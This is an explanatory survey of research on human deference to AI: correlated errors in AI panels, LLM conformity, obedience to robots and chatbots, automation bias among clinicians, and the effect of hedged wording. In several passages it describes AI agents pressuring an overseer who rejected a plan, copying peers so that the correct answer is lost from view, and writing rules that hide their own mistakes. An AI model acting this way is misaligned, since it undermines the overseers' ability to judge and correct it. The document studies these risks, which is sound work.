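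### How much evidence is in a unanimous panel?

If people follow AIs that agree because they take the agreement as evidence, they need to know how strong that evidence is. Five AIs count as five opinions only if they make their mistakes independently.

Suppose that n advisers each estimate a number. Their errors all have the same variance σ², and the errors of any two advisers have correlation r. The error of their average then has variance

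σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With independent advisers, r is 0 and this is simply σ²/n. The effective number of independent opinions is the number of independent advisers whose average would be equally accurate:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five AIs with an error correlation of 0.6 count as about 1.5 independent opinions (5/3.4). Adding more AIs barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

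Measured correlations can be higher than this. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula, the three models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range among human forecasters, so three people would count as roughly 1.9 to 2.5.

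Agreement on a yes-or-no verdict is also weaker evidence when the AIs' errors are correlated. Suppose three AIs are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, a unanimous verdict is right 93% of the time. If they are copies of one model that always answer alike, it is right only 70% of the time, because the second and third verdicts add no information. If they give one common answer in 60% of cases and answer independently in the rest, the correlation is 0.6 and a unanimous verdict is right about 74% of the time.

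Correlation between the AIs' errors can change whether a rater should defer to them. Suppose a rater is right 75% of the time, makes errors unrelated to the AIs', and disagrees with all three of them. By the formula from the previous section, the panel is right in 81% of such disagreements if its members' errors are independent, so she should switch. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the figure is 49% and she would do just as well to keep her own answer, but she can't tell the two panels apart from what she sees on her screen.

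Using better models may not solve the problem, because the mistakes they still make are more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. This happened substantially more often when the models were individually accurate, and also when they came from the same developer or shared a base architecture.

Language models conform too, which gives AIs that see each other's answers another reason to agree. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) tested 11 models that are now old. When six other agents gave the same wrong answer, GPT-4o got wrong 24% of the questions it had answered correctly alone. This rose to 38% if the six had been right in earlier rounds.

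Current models still conform to a group. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, asked six of them, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, to choose between two words to fill a gap in a sentence. They put each question to a model 100 times, then another 100 times with a list of invented participants who had all chosen the word the model picked less often. When the model had readily produced both words by itself, one invented participant made it choose the less favoured word 22 percentage points more often on average, and ten made it do so 49 points more often. When the group's word had a very different meaning from the model's usual choice, the models almost never followed. If this holds beyond gap-filling, models that confer will tend to settle on plausible mistakes, which are harder for people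 to catch than absurd ones.

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) found in *LLMs Trust Their Own* that a model's conformity also depends on who its peers are. They showed 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the same wrong answer from seven peers. The models adopted it in 13.3% of trials when the peers had no group label and in 17.4% when the peers were labelled as fellow AI assistants. Asking the models to reason step by step halved the rate for unlabelled peers, to 6.7%.

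Adding a peer who gave the right answer did not reliably make the models less likely to follow a wrong majority. When that peer belonged to the same group as the majority, conformity stayed about the same. When the majority shared the model's group and the correct peer came from another, the models followed the majority more often, in 21.4% of trials compared with 16.7% without the correct peer. So when agents discuss a question before reporting, they can abandon the right answer before anyone checks the result. An overseer who sees only the final verdict cannot tell whether the agents reached it separately or copied it from one another.

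## Do people obey a robot or an AI that gives the orders?

An AI can also put pressure on people by telling them what to do. In the experiments with AI panels, participants were deciding what to believe, and agreement among the AIs was some evidence about that. When someone wants to stop a task but carries on because an authority insists, the insistence gives her little reason to change her mind. Obedience experiments can therefore detect social pressure that is hard to see in experiments about facts.

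Most of this research borrows its design from Stanley Milgram. In his 1963 study, which *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) outlines, 40 men aged 20 to 50 came to Yale University one at a time and met two people hired by Milgram, one playing the experimenter and the other a fellow volunteer, the "learner". The participant was the "teacher", who had to give the learner an electric shock for each wrong answer and raise the voltage every time. The shocks were fake, but the teacher didn't know that. When he hesitated, the experimenter urged him on with a fixed series of prods, ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on."

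In Milgram's best-known result, 65% of participants went to the highest shock level, but obedience depended heavily on the situation. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority* reports rates from 0% to 92.5% across Milgram's variations, and an average of about 43% in a later meta-analysis. The rate changed with the teacher's distance from the learner, the institution running the study, and whether the experimenter was in the room.

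### Robots in the experimenter's place

Several teams have replaced the shocks with a tedious task, which is easier to get approved by an ethics committee. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Cormier, Newman and colleagues asked people at the University of Manitoba to rename image files by hand, changing the ending from .jpg to .png, in batches that grew from ten files to 5,000. The researchers said they needed the data to train a machine learning system, and told participants three times that they could leave whenever they liked. The experimenter was a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat for half the participants and a Nao, a 58 cm tall humanoid robot with a childlike voice, for the other half. A person hidden in the next room controlled the robot.

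When a participant tried to quit, the experimenter answered with up to four prods, from a request to continue to "The experiment requires that you continue." The session ended after 80 minutes, or earlier if the participant resisted every prod. With the actor, 86% of people were still renaming files at the end, compared with 46% with the robot. *Can robots be managers, too?* (World Economic Forum, 2014), by Cormier and his supervisor James Young, reports that people argued with the robot and offered it compromises. Some said afterwards that they had carried on even though they thought it might be broken.

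The robot's body seems to matter little. Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please continue, we need more data*, used the same task and found that 46% of participants obeyed the humanoid robot, 38% obeyed a disc-shaped robot and 50% obeyed a computer server with lights. They found no effect of body type, or of whether people believed the robot was acting by itself, and suggested that its perceived authority matters more. Their figures for the human and the humanoid robot are identical to those from 2013, so they probably come from the same participants rather than a replication.

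Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025), a separate team in Poland, repeated the comparison in *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*. In their study, 63% of participants obeyed a humanoid robot and 75% obeyed a human. People also worked more slowly and less effectively for the robot. Continuing a task is only part of obeying, since a person can follow an order while putting less effort into it.

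*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (Haring, Satterfield and colleagues, 2021) measured how long people complied rather than whether they complied to the end. Participants practised finding military vehicles in blurry radar images, and a "coach" gave feedback after each image. They could ask to move on to a test at any time. The first four times they asked, the coach urged them to keep practising, in words modelled on Milgram's prods, and they could agree or ask again. The fifth request ended the practice. There was no test, and the on-screen scores were invented to look just good enough to pass.

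The table gives the average extra practice after the first request to stop, for 60 civilians and 91 cadets at the US Air Force Academy.

| Coach | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 21.5 minutes, 86 images | 27.6 minutes, 121 images |
| Nao (small humanoid) | 9.6 minutes, 28 images | 8.8 minutes, 29 images |
| Modified Roomba (small disc) | 9.8 minutes, 32 images | 11.4 minutes, 42 images |
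| Baxter (humanoid, about six feet tall) | not used | 7.8 minutes, 33 images |

Civilians practiced for an average of more than five extra minutes after each of the human coach's four prompts, and about two and a half after each of a robot's. Compliance did not differ significantly among the three robots, which fits the Manitoba finding about bodies. People complied no more with a life-sized robot than with a small one, and military training did not make the cadets noticeably more obedient to machines. Seeing the coach in person rather than on a video screen had at most a small effect. Haring and colleagues had published part of the cadet data in 2019, so the 2019 and 2021 papers are not independent confirmations.

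Ten minutes is still a long time to continue a task after asking to stop, but continuing may have been partly sensible. The participants believed a test was coming, and the second prompt said that their performance could be improved. They may have practised longer because they believed the prompt, even if it was false, as they might believe a coach who said they needed more practice.

*Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) reports a version of Milgram's experiment in which either a professor or a robot told people to shock someone in the next room. About 90% obeyed to the end in both groups. For ethical reasons, the procedure stops after ten buttons, at a supposed 150 volts (Science in Poland), so the 90% can't be compared with the 65% of Milgram's participants who went to 450 volts.

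Each group had only 20 people, so even if exactly 90% obeyed in both, the true rates could differ by nearly 20 percentage points in either direction. The shortened procedure is also poor at telling a strong authority from a weaker one. When Dariusz Doliński and colleagues ran it earlier with a human experimenter, in a replication covered by the magazine The Psychologist, about 90% also went to the end. If nearly everyone complies whoever is asking, the test can't show that a robot has as much authority as a professor.

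### Robots that advise or guide

Being in charge can make a robot less persuasive. Shane Saunderson and Goldie Nejat (2021) had a robot called Pepper try to change people's answers in attention and memory tasks. Scientific American's *To Better Persuade a Human, a Robot Should Use This Trick* describes one task in which a volunteer heard a list of directions, said where on a grid they led, and then heard Pepper suggest a different square. Pepper persuaded people more when a human ran the session and introduced it as the participant's peer than when it was in charge and controlled rewards and penalties. When it was in charge, it persuaded about 25% of men and 45% of women, according to Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*. Saunderson speculates that the men felt threatened.

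Paul Robinette and colleagues (2016) found that people followed a robot presented as an emergency guide even after it had made mistakes. They recruited 42 volunteers, most of them students, and had a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" lead them to a conference room. Schneier recounts in *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* that for some of them the robot first went into the wrong room and drove round in circles. Later, smoke filled the corridor, an alarm went off, and the robot pointed to an unfamiliar exit instead of the door they had come in through. All 26 participants in the main experiment followed it, including the half who had just watched it get lost.

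The evacuation is better evidence of misplaced trust than of obedience, because nobody ordered these participants to do anything. They had little time, and the label gave them a reason to think the robot had information about the building. The robot's earlier failure apparently didn't raise enough doubt to make people choose the door they knew.

### Rules and instructions from a chatbot

Laboratory robots are a poor substitute for today's AI, which most people encounter as text on a screen. Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, tested whether people would follow a pointless rule if ChatGPT had set it. They recruited 977 Americans online in December 2025. Each participant saw 20 coins, worth 10 cents apiece, disappear one per second, and could press a "Stop" button to keep whatever was left. The rule was to wait until a minus sign changed to a plus, which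 happened after 12 seconds. Following it cost at least $1.20 of a possible $2.00. Breaking it carried no penalty and hurt nobody, and participants had to answer questions showing that they understood how they would be paid.

The researchers told 487 people that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and told 490 that another user of the recruitment site had chosen it. Both statements had some basis, since in a pilot 28% of 291 users had said they would impose the rule, and ChatGPT had chosen it in 45 of 100 separate chats.

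People followed the rule at nearly the same rate whether it came from ChatGPT (64.3%) or a person (63.9%). The rates passed a formal test of equivalence, which rules out a difference larger than 6.7 percentage points, although Suri and colleagues had predicted that more people would follow the human's rule. Participants felt much less close to ChatGPT than to a fellow user (3.9 against 5.7 on an 11-point scale), but this didn't make them less willing to obey its rule.

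This is the largest and most recent comparison of its kind, but it is less informative about AI authority than its title suggests. The human rule-setter was another online worker, who had no more right to give orders than the participant did. In related work, the team found similar compliance whether the rule came from the experimenter, a political ally, an opponent or a stranger. Around a third of participants also said they would follow the rule no matter how many other people broke it. Most of the 64% therefore seems to reflect a general respect for rules, and attributing the rule to an AI neither increased nor reduced that respect.

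*When Humans Obey AI* looks at orders to do something wrong. Over six studies with 972 people, it develops a ten-item questionnaire on whether someone sees AI as a legitimate authority and defers to it. In the last study, a GPT-4o chatbot acting as the experimenter told participants to cheat in a die-rolling task, and those with higher scores were more dishonest.

This correlation helps identify who is likely to cheat when an AI tells them to, but it doesn't show how much of the cheating the AI caused. High scorers also tended to score higher on the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, and people with those traits may cheat more without any encouragement. The paper proposes two routes to obedience, one through submission and the other through dominance and exploitation, and people on the second route may welcome the AI's order as an excuse to cheat.

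### Why the results differ

People obeyed humans clearly more than robots when the task was long and dull and they had to keep refusing someone face to face. By the third or fourth prod, the experimenter was saying little that was new, and the remaining pressure was mostly the awkwardness of saying no again. That awkwardness seems to be weaker with a robot, just as adults in the robot versions of Asch's experiment felt free to contradict a whole group of machines. In the coin task, the rule-setter was only a name in the instructions, so participants had nobody to refuse, and the gap between human and machine disappeared.

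Some of the human advantage may also come from the particular people chosen for the role. The Manitoba study used one actor, and Haring and colleagues used one woman as the coach for all the civilians and another for all the cadets. If these people were unusually commanding or likeable, the experiments overstate how much more people generally obey a human than a robot.

A harder problem is that in every one of these studies, researchers recruited the participants, introduced the robot and gave it its role. Someone who renames files for a robot may be doing it for the university. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* quotes Cormier and colleagues' own warning about "a deflection of the authority role from the robot to a person." If that happened, the 46% partly measures obedience to people.

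The radar experiment reduced this influence because the experimenter left the room and participants didn't know she was still watching through a webcam. Some talked back to the robot in strong language, which suggests they felt unobserved. They still practised for about ten more minutes. But the experiment had no group without a coach, as Haring and colleagues acknowledge, so nobody knows how long people would have continued if a plain message on the screen had told them to.

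### When the person is in charge

Oversight reverses the roles used in these experiments. An employer, or sometimes the law, gives the overseer the right to reject the AI's output or stop the AI, and the AI has no rank. The 46% therefore does not estimate the share of overseers who would give in to an AI.

If people obeyed the robots partly because a researcher backed the robots' orders, an overseer whose employer backs her should find it easier to refuse. Obedience experiments also measure what happens after a person has decided to stop. An overseer can fail much earlier, by never noticing that anything is wrong, and these experiments don't measure that.

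The experiments are most relevant when an AI pushes back against a refusal. Suppose an engineer rejects an AI agent's plan to delete some old records, and the agent replies that it can't finish the job otherwise and asks again. That may be true, and if so, she could reasonably change her mind. But if the agent asks a third time without giving a new reason, its request works like one of the Manitoba prods. Researchers could separate the effect of reasons from the effect of pressure by repeating a request to some overseers with a new argument and to others without one. If approvals rose in the second group, that would be a sign of pressure.

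There is some evidence that a machine can influence the person giving it orders. Briggs and Scheutz had people command a Nao robot to knock down three towers made of aluminium cans. The robot first finished building the red tower and said it was proud of it. It then obeyed some participants, but with others it protested and acted distressed when told to knock the red tower down. Participants whose robot protested were significantly less likely to finish the task.

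The robot had no authority over them, so obedience can't explain this. They may have felt sorry for it, or guessed that its designers wanted the tower left standing. Sparing a tower of cans also harms no one, whereas an overseer who gives in to a protesting AI may let real harm happen. Still, the experiment has the same structure as oversight, with a person in command and a machine that objects, and the objection changed what people did.

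Some people who officially oversee an AI are subordinate to one in practice. A company can make a rater responsible for checking one AI while another AI assigns her work, sets her deadlines and scores her accuracy. Haring and colleagues call informal power that a superior hands down in this way "delegated authority", and the robots in their experiments had it. The results of the obedience experiments and the coin task apply fairly directly to this rater. If an AI writes the guidelines for rating answers, she will probably follow them about as faithfully as if a colleague had written them, including any rule that makes the AI's own mistakes harder to report.

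An AI without such power may have more influence. Pepper got people to change more answers as a peer than as a boss, and people followed the evacuation robot when all it had was a label and a direction to point in. Most overseers work with an assistant that makes suggestions and leaves the decision to them, so they have no orders to resist.

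## Do wrong machine recommendations pull professionals off correct answers?

Pilots were among the first professionals to use machines that recommend an action but leave the decision to a person. In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how crews used new cockpit computers that monitored the aircraft's systems and suggested how to respond to problems. Pilots sometimes relied on the computer instead of checking their instruments, which Mosier and Skitka called automation bias.

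Acting on wrong advice is an error of commission. In one flight-simulator study, every pilot who got a false alert to shut down an engine did so, although they insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced its power to idle. Professionals can also make errors of omission, missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced air-traffic controllers a device that warned them several minutes before two aircraft would come too close. When the device failed near the end of the simulation, considerably fewer controllers noticed the conflict than when they worked without it.

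In 2010, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military. As *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises, they attributed both automation bias and complacency (poor monitoring of a machine that seems reliable) to how people divide their attention. Busy people shift attention away from whatever the machine appears to be handling. They also described three routes to an error of commission. People may not look at the evidence that contradicts the machine, may look without taking it in, or may see it and discount it. Only people who discount the evidence are in the position of Asch's subjects, who knew that their eyes and the group disagreed.

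### Wrong scores on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was an AI system. They assigned each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard code for breast-imaging findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. The suggested category was right for all of the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

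| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that the very experienced radiologists had more than 15 years of experience on average but still got fewer than half of the cases right when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

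Dratsch and colleagues compared correct advice with wrong advice and reported no readings without advice, so these figures don't show how many correct answers the suggestions overturned. Part of the 60-point gap among inexperienced radiologists exists because correct suggestions helped them. For example, if they would have scored 60% without advice, correct advice raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong advice lowered it by 40.

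In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that the system was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but not a reliable estimate of how often it does so at work.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, did include unaided readings. Ten readers from the British breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the tool had missed. Readers caught a median of 71% of these cancers (about ten) on their own and 39% (between five and six) with the AI. Their errors were omissions, and eye-tracking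 showed that they fixated on these 14 cancers slightly less often with the AI, at 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47.

False alarms had the opposite effect. On 14 cases without cancer that the AI had wrongly flagged, readers correctly cleared a median of 21% alone and 39% with the AI. The tool showed a suspicion score with each flag, and low scores may have reassured readers. In an example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the AI flagged three regions of a normal mammogram with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%, and the number of readers who wrongly marked it fell from six to two. But everyone worked without the AI first, so the design cannot separate the effect of the AI from that of the order. Readers may also have become less inclined to report anything as suspicious in the second session, which would explain both results.

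*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that false alarms misled inexperienced readers of brain scans. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, these readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 23% of readings, compared with 63% when they read the same scans without AI. The most experienced readers gave that rating 63% of the time with or without AI. The study had only nine readers, so experts in general may not be as resistant to false alarms.

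### ChatGPT with planted errors

The radiologists in these experiments received advice as a category or a mark on an image. Qazi and colleagues tested advice from a chatbot in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In the summer of 2025, they recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside ordinary reference material. Half of the physicians saw the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

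Three physicians scored the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), participants earned points for plausible diagnoses, findings that supported or opposed each one, their top diagnosis and sensible next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with the planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Accuracy on the top diagnosis was 90.5% with error-free advice and 76.1% with the planted errors.

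The 73.3% averages all six cases, but only three had planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the physicians offered flawed advice scored about 62% on the altered ones, some 23 points below the control group. The effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

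As in the mammogram experiment, nobody worked without AI, so some of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than from being misled by bad advice. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped, but physicians were still vulnerable after its 20 hours of training. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* has since tested a further safeguard.

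### How often does a correct answer change?

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant displayed suggestions in some consultations. In the rest, it generated suggestions that the doctors never saw, so that the researchers could measure how often doctors made the AI's mistakes without seeing its advice. When the AI was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its mistake 55.8% of the time if the suggestion was visible and 38.8% of the time if it was hidden.

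More than two-thirds of the agreement with the AI's errors would probably have occurred anyway, since hard cases mislead both doctors and AI. The AI's influence may account for the remaining 17 points, but that difference was not statistically significant (P = .09). Overall, the assistant helped. Doctors had the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. One of the study's three affiliations is the company that makes the assistant.

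Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, then to do so again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. Wrong AI advice overturned a previously correct estimate at a rate of about 7%, within the 6% to 11% range that an earlier review had found across medical specialties. This rate may overstate the AI's influence, because people sometimes give a different estimate weeks later even without advice.

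The AI's estimate influenced the experts' final answers nearly as much as their own first estimates did. Rosbach and colleagues treat this as anchoring, giving too much weight to a number one has just seen. But weighting the two estimates about equally can be sensible, and the experts performed better overall with the AI.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) showed pictures of aircraft to 236 future army officers, all cadets at West Point, for seven or ten seconds and asked whether each aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. The cadets then got a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. On the easier pictures, they switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of the rounds with AI advice, compared with 9% for 702 members of the public of similar age and education. About half of the advice was wrong by design, so these figures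 correspond to roughly 8% and 18% of the rounds in which the AI was wrong.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference. However, the cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice pictures right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing, so many members of the public who switched were probably giving up a guess.

Some professionals resist wrong advice well. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study by Orson Xu and colleagues in which primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions as accurately as usual even when the AI was wrong. Medical students deferred to the AI more, and the physicians resisted less when they saw its answer before forming their own. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no detectable difference between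 the clinical notes of doctors who had a chatbot's report and those who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show how doctors respond when a report is wrong.

### Why people follow, and whether it is conformity

Following a recommendation saves effort. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) treat reliance as a trade-off between the effort of checking an AI's answer and the benefit of doing so. If they are right, people should catch more errors when checking becomes easier. Consistent with this, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking an answer easier than doing the task alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people on an annotation task. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions labelled as coming from an AI when a correction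 took extra work.

Workload can have a similar effect without any such calculation. People who are juggling several tasks monitor a machine less closely, especially if it has always been right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when an aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An AI that rarely fails may therefore be the hardest to oversee. The evidence on time pressure is less clear. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, people under time pressure didn't abandon correct estimates for wrong advice more often, but they relied more on the AI and made larger errors. People also show automation bias when they have only one task, so workload can't be the whole explanation.

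People may also believe that the machine is more accurate than they are. The ten correct suggestions at the start of the mammogram experiment encouraged this belief, and participants in the annotation experiment who viewed AI favourably corrected fewer errors. West Point cadets switched almost twice as often when Kahn and colleagues described the source as extensively tested (8.5% versus 4.6%), which is a reasonable response to a statement about reliability.

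Finally, people may feel less responsible for a task they share with a machine and put in less effort, as they often do when working with another person. In the cockpit research, holding people accountable for their accuracy reduced automation bias, but adding a second crew member did not. Accountability might work by making people check more carefully, so this result also fits the explanation that people rely on the machine to save effort.

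Conformity requires a judgement to change. A radiologist who overlooks a tumour because the AI did not mark it has not conformed, since she never reached a view that conflicted with the AI's. The same is true of someone who skips a check to save time, or who leaves it to the machine because they feel less responsible. But believing that the machine is competent can lead someone to discount contrary evidence they have seen, and this is informational influence.

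This influence seems to depend little on whether the adviser is a machine. Susanne Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave physicians diagnostic advice written by people, but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), wrong advice lowered accuracy regardless of its supposed source. The AI label also made little difference to Kahn and colleagues' participants.

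None of these experiments tested for normative influence, such as a wish to avoid the awkwardness of contradicting an AI. Fear of blame at work could have a similar effect, though that pressure would come from courts and employers rather than from the AI. Sánchez points out that a clinician who rejects a correct recommendation may be liable for disregarding available information.

### When people reject the machine

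Professionals also reject correct machine recommendations. Kahn and colleagues found that both cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed wrong advice. They cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected correct output from the ship's combat system.

Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use algorithms even when they do better than people. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) showed that it can follow from seeing an algorithm make mistakes. Participants who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than on a human forecaster, even when they had seen the algorithm do better. Jennifer Logg and colleagues (2019) found the reverse, known as algorithm appreciation. People gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.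 Experienced forecasters, however, gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, which made them less accurate.

The two results are compatible, because Dietvorst's participants had watched the algorithm fail and Logg's generally had not. An overseer who approves an AI's wrong answer and never learns it was wrong has no reason to trust the AI less.

A randomised trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, shows that professionals can leave much good advice unused. Fifty American physicians worked through complex written cases, and half of the physicians had access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have prompted GPT-4 badly or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not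 test these explanations.

A meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) similarly found that, across many tasks, people working with an AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Teams tended to be less accurate than the stronger partner alone when that partner was the AI, and more accurate when it was the human. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference, as Vicente and Matute (2026) note in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*.

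These losses are hard to blame on conformity. A person who always copied a stronger AI would do as well as the AI, so a team that does worse must have rejected correct advice more often than it corrected the AI's mistakes. The same team could still accept many of those mistakes. AI support can bring large benefits in tasks that suit it. Sánchez describes a Swedish screening trial with nearly 106,000 women in which AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000, with no significant increase in cancers that appeared between screenings.

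### After the machine is gone

If people merely go along with an AI, they should stop making its errors once its help ends. Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute tested this in 2023 with a simulated medical task. Participants classified tissue images as positive or negative for an invented disease, with help from an AI that systematically made the same kind of error. Although they could do the task well alone and the AI's errors were easy to notice, many followed its wrong recommendations and kept making the same errors after the help stopped.

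Vicente and Matute used the same procedure in their 2026 experiments. Each image had dark and light cells in proportions from 60/40 to 80/20, and the diagnosis depended on which colour was more common. Participants classified 60 images with the AI and then 25 without it. In one experiment, 78 people who worked without the AI throughout made fewer errors than people who had its help, even those the researchers had warned that it could be wrong. This is direct evidence that, at least for this task, an AI caused people to make errors they would otherwise have avoided.

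The task was nearly as easy as judging Asch's lines, and adults mostly contradict robots when the answer is that clear. The medical setting may explain the different result here. A participant who sees a supposed diagnostic expert repeatedly treat one kind of sample the same way might conclude that she has misunderstood the rule. Errors that persist without the AI suggest that participants came to believe its answers (conversion) rather than just going along with them (compliance). The participants in the first 2026 experiment were university students with no medical knowledge of the invented disease, and professionals with years of practice may be less likely to adopt an AI's errors.

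There is less evidence about professionals, and it concerns lost vigilance rather than errors picked up from AI. Sánchez reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for precancerous growths in the bowel. They found at least one such growth in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the three months after. The doctors may have become used to the AI pointing things out, but the mix of patients they examined without it may also have changed.

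People can also pick up an AI's bias and pass it on to later systems. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot trained an algorithm on slightly biased human judgements, and the algorithm amplified the bias. New participants who interacted with the algorithm then became more biased themselves, often without realising how much it had influenced them. The effect was stronger than when people interacted only with other people, partly because the algorithm's bias was larger and partly because of how participants perceived an AI. People who worked with an accurate algorithm got better at the task. If developers train the next system on the judgements of people who have become more biased, the bias can grow again.

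## Do confident wording and fluent explanations persuade people when the AI is wrong?

Wrong advice can mislead people through what it recommends or through how the AI presents it. The experiments with radiologists and physicians can't separate these effects, because all participants saw the advice in the same style. Other researchers have kept the AI's answer the same and changed only how sure it sounds or how much it explains.

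### Answers that sound unsure

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 Americans eight hard yes-or-no questions about medicine. Everyone could search the web, and three of the four groups could also read answers from a supposed AI search engine. The researchers chose four right answers and four wrong ones from Microsoft's Copilot and left them almost unchanged. One group saw the answers with no added hedge. For another, half of the answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For the third, half opened with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but".

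| Group | Same answer as the AI | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain AI answers | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedges had a significant effect compared with plain answers. But agreement and accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of hedge, so the study doesn't establish that the pronoun matters.

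When a plain AI answer was wrong, people answered correctly 33.0% of the time, compared with 64.7% for people without the AI. One likely reason is that people with plain AI answers searched the web less often. They reported doing their own search on 19% of questions, compared with 93% for people without the AI.

Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The hedges seem to have worked by prompting people to check. In the first-person group, people searched the web on 34% of hedged questions and 23% of the others. Hedges raised their accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when it was right. With an AI that is wrong half the time, this improves accuracy overall. If the same rates held for a better AI, random hedging would reduce overall accuracy once the AI was right more than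 about 74% of the time.

In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 88% with "I'm sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". Every figure is a multiple of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase. Small differences between phrases could therefore be due to chance, but the gap between 4% and 88% is too large for chance to explain.

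### "90% sure"

Following a confident AI is sensible if its confidence tracks its accuracy. An AI is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90% of the answers it labels "90% sure" are correct.

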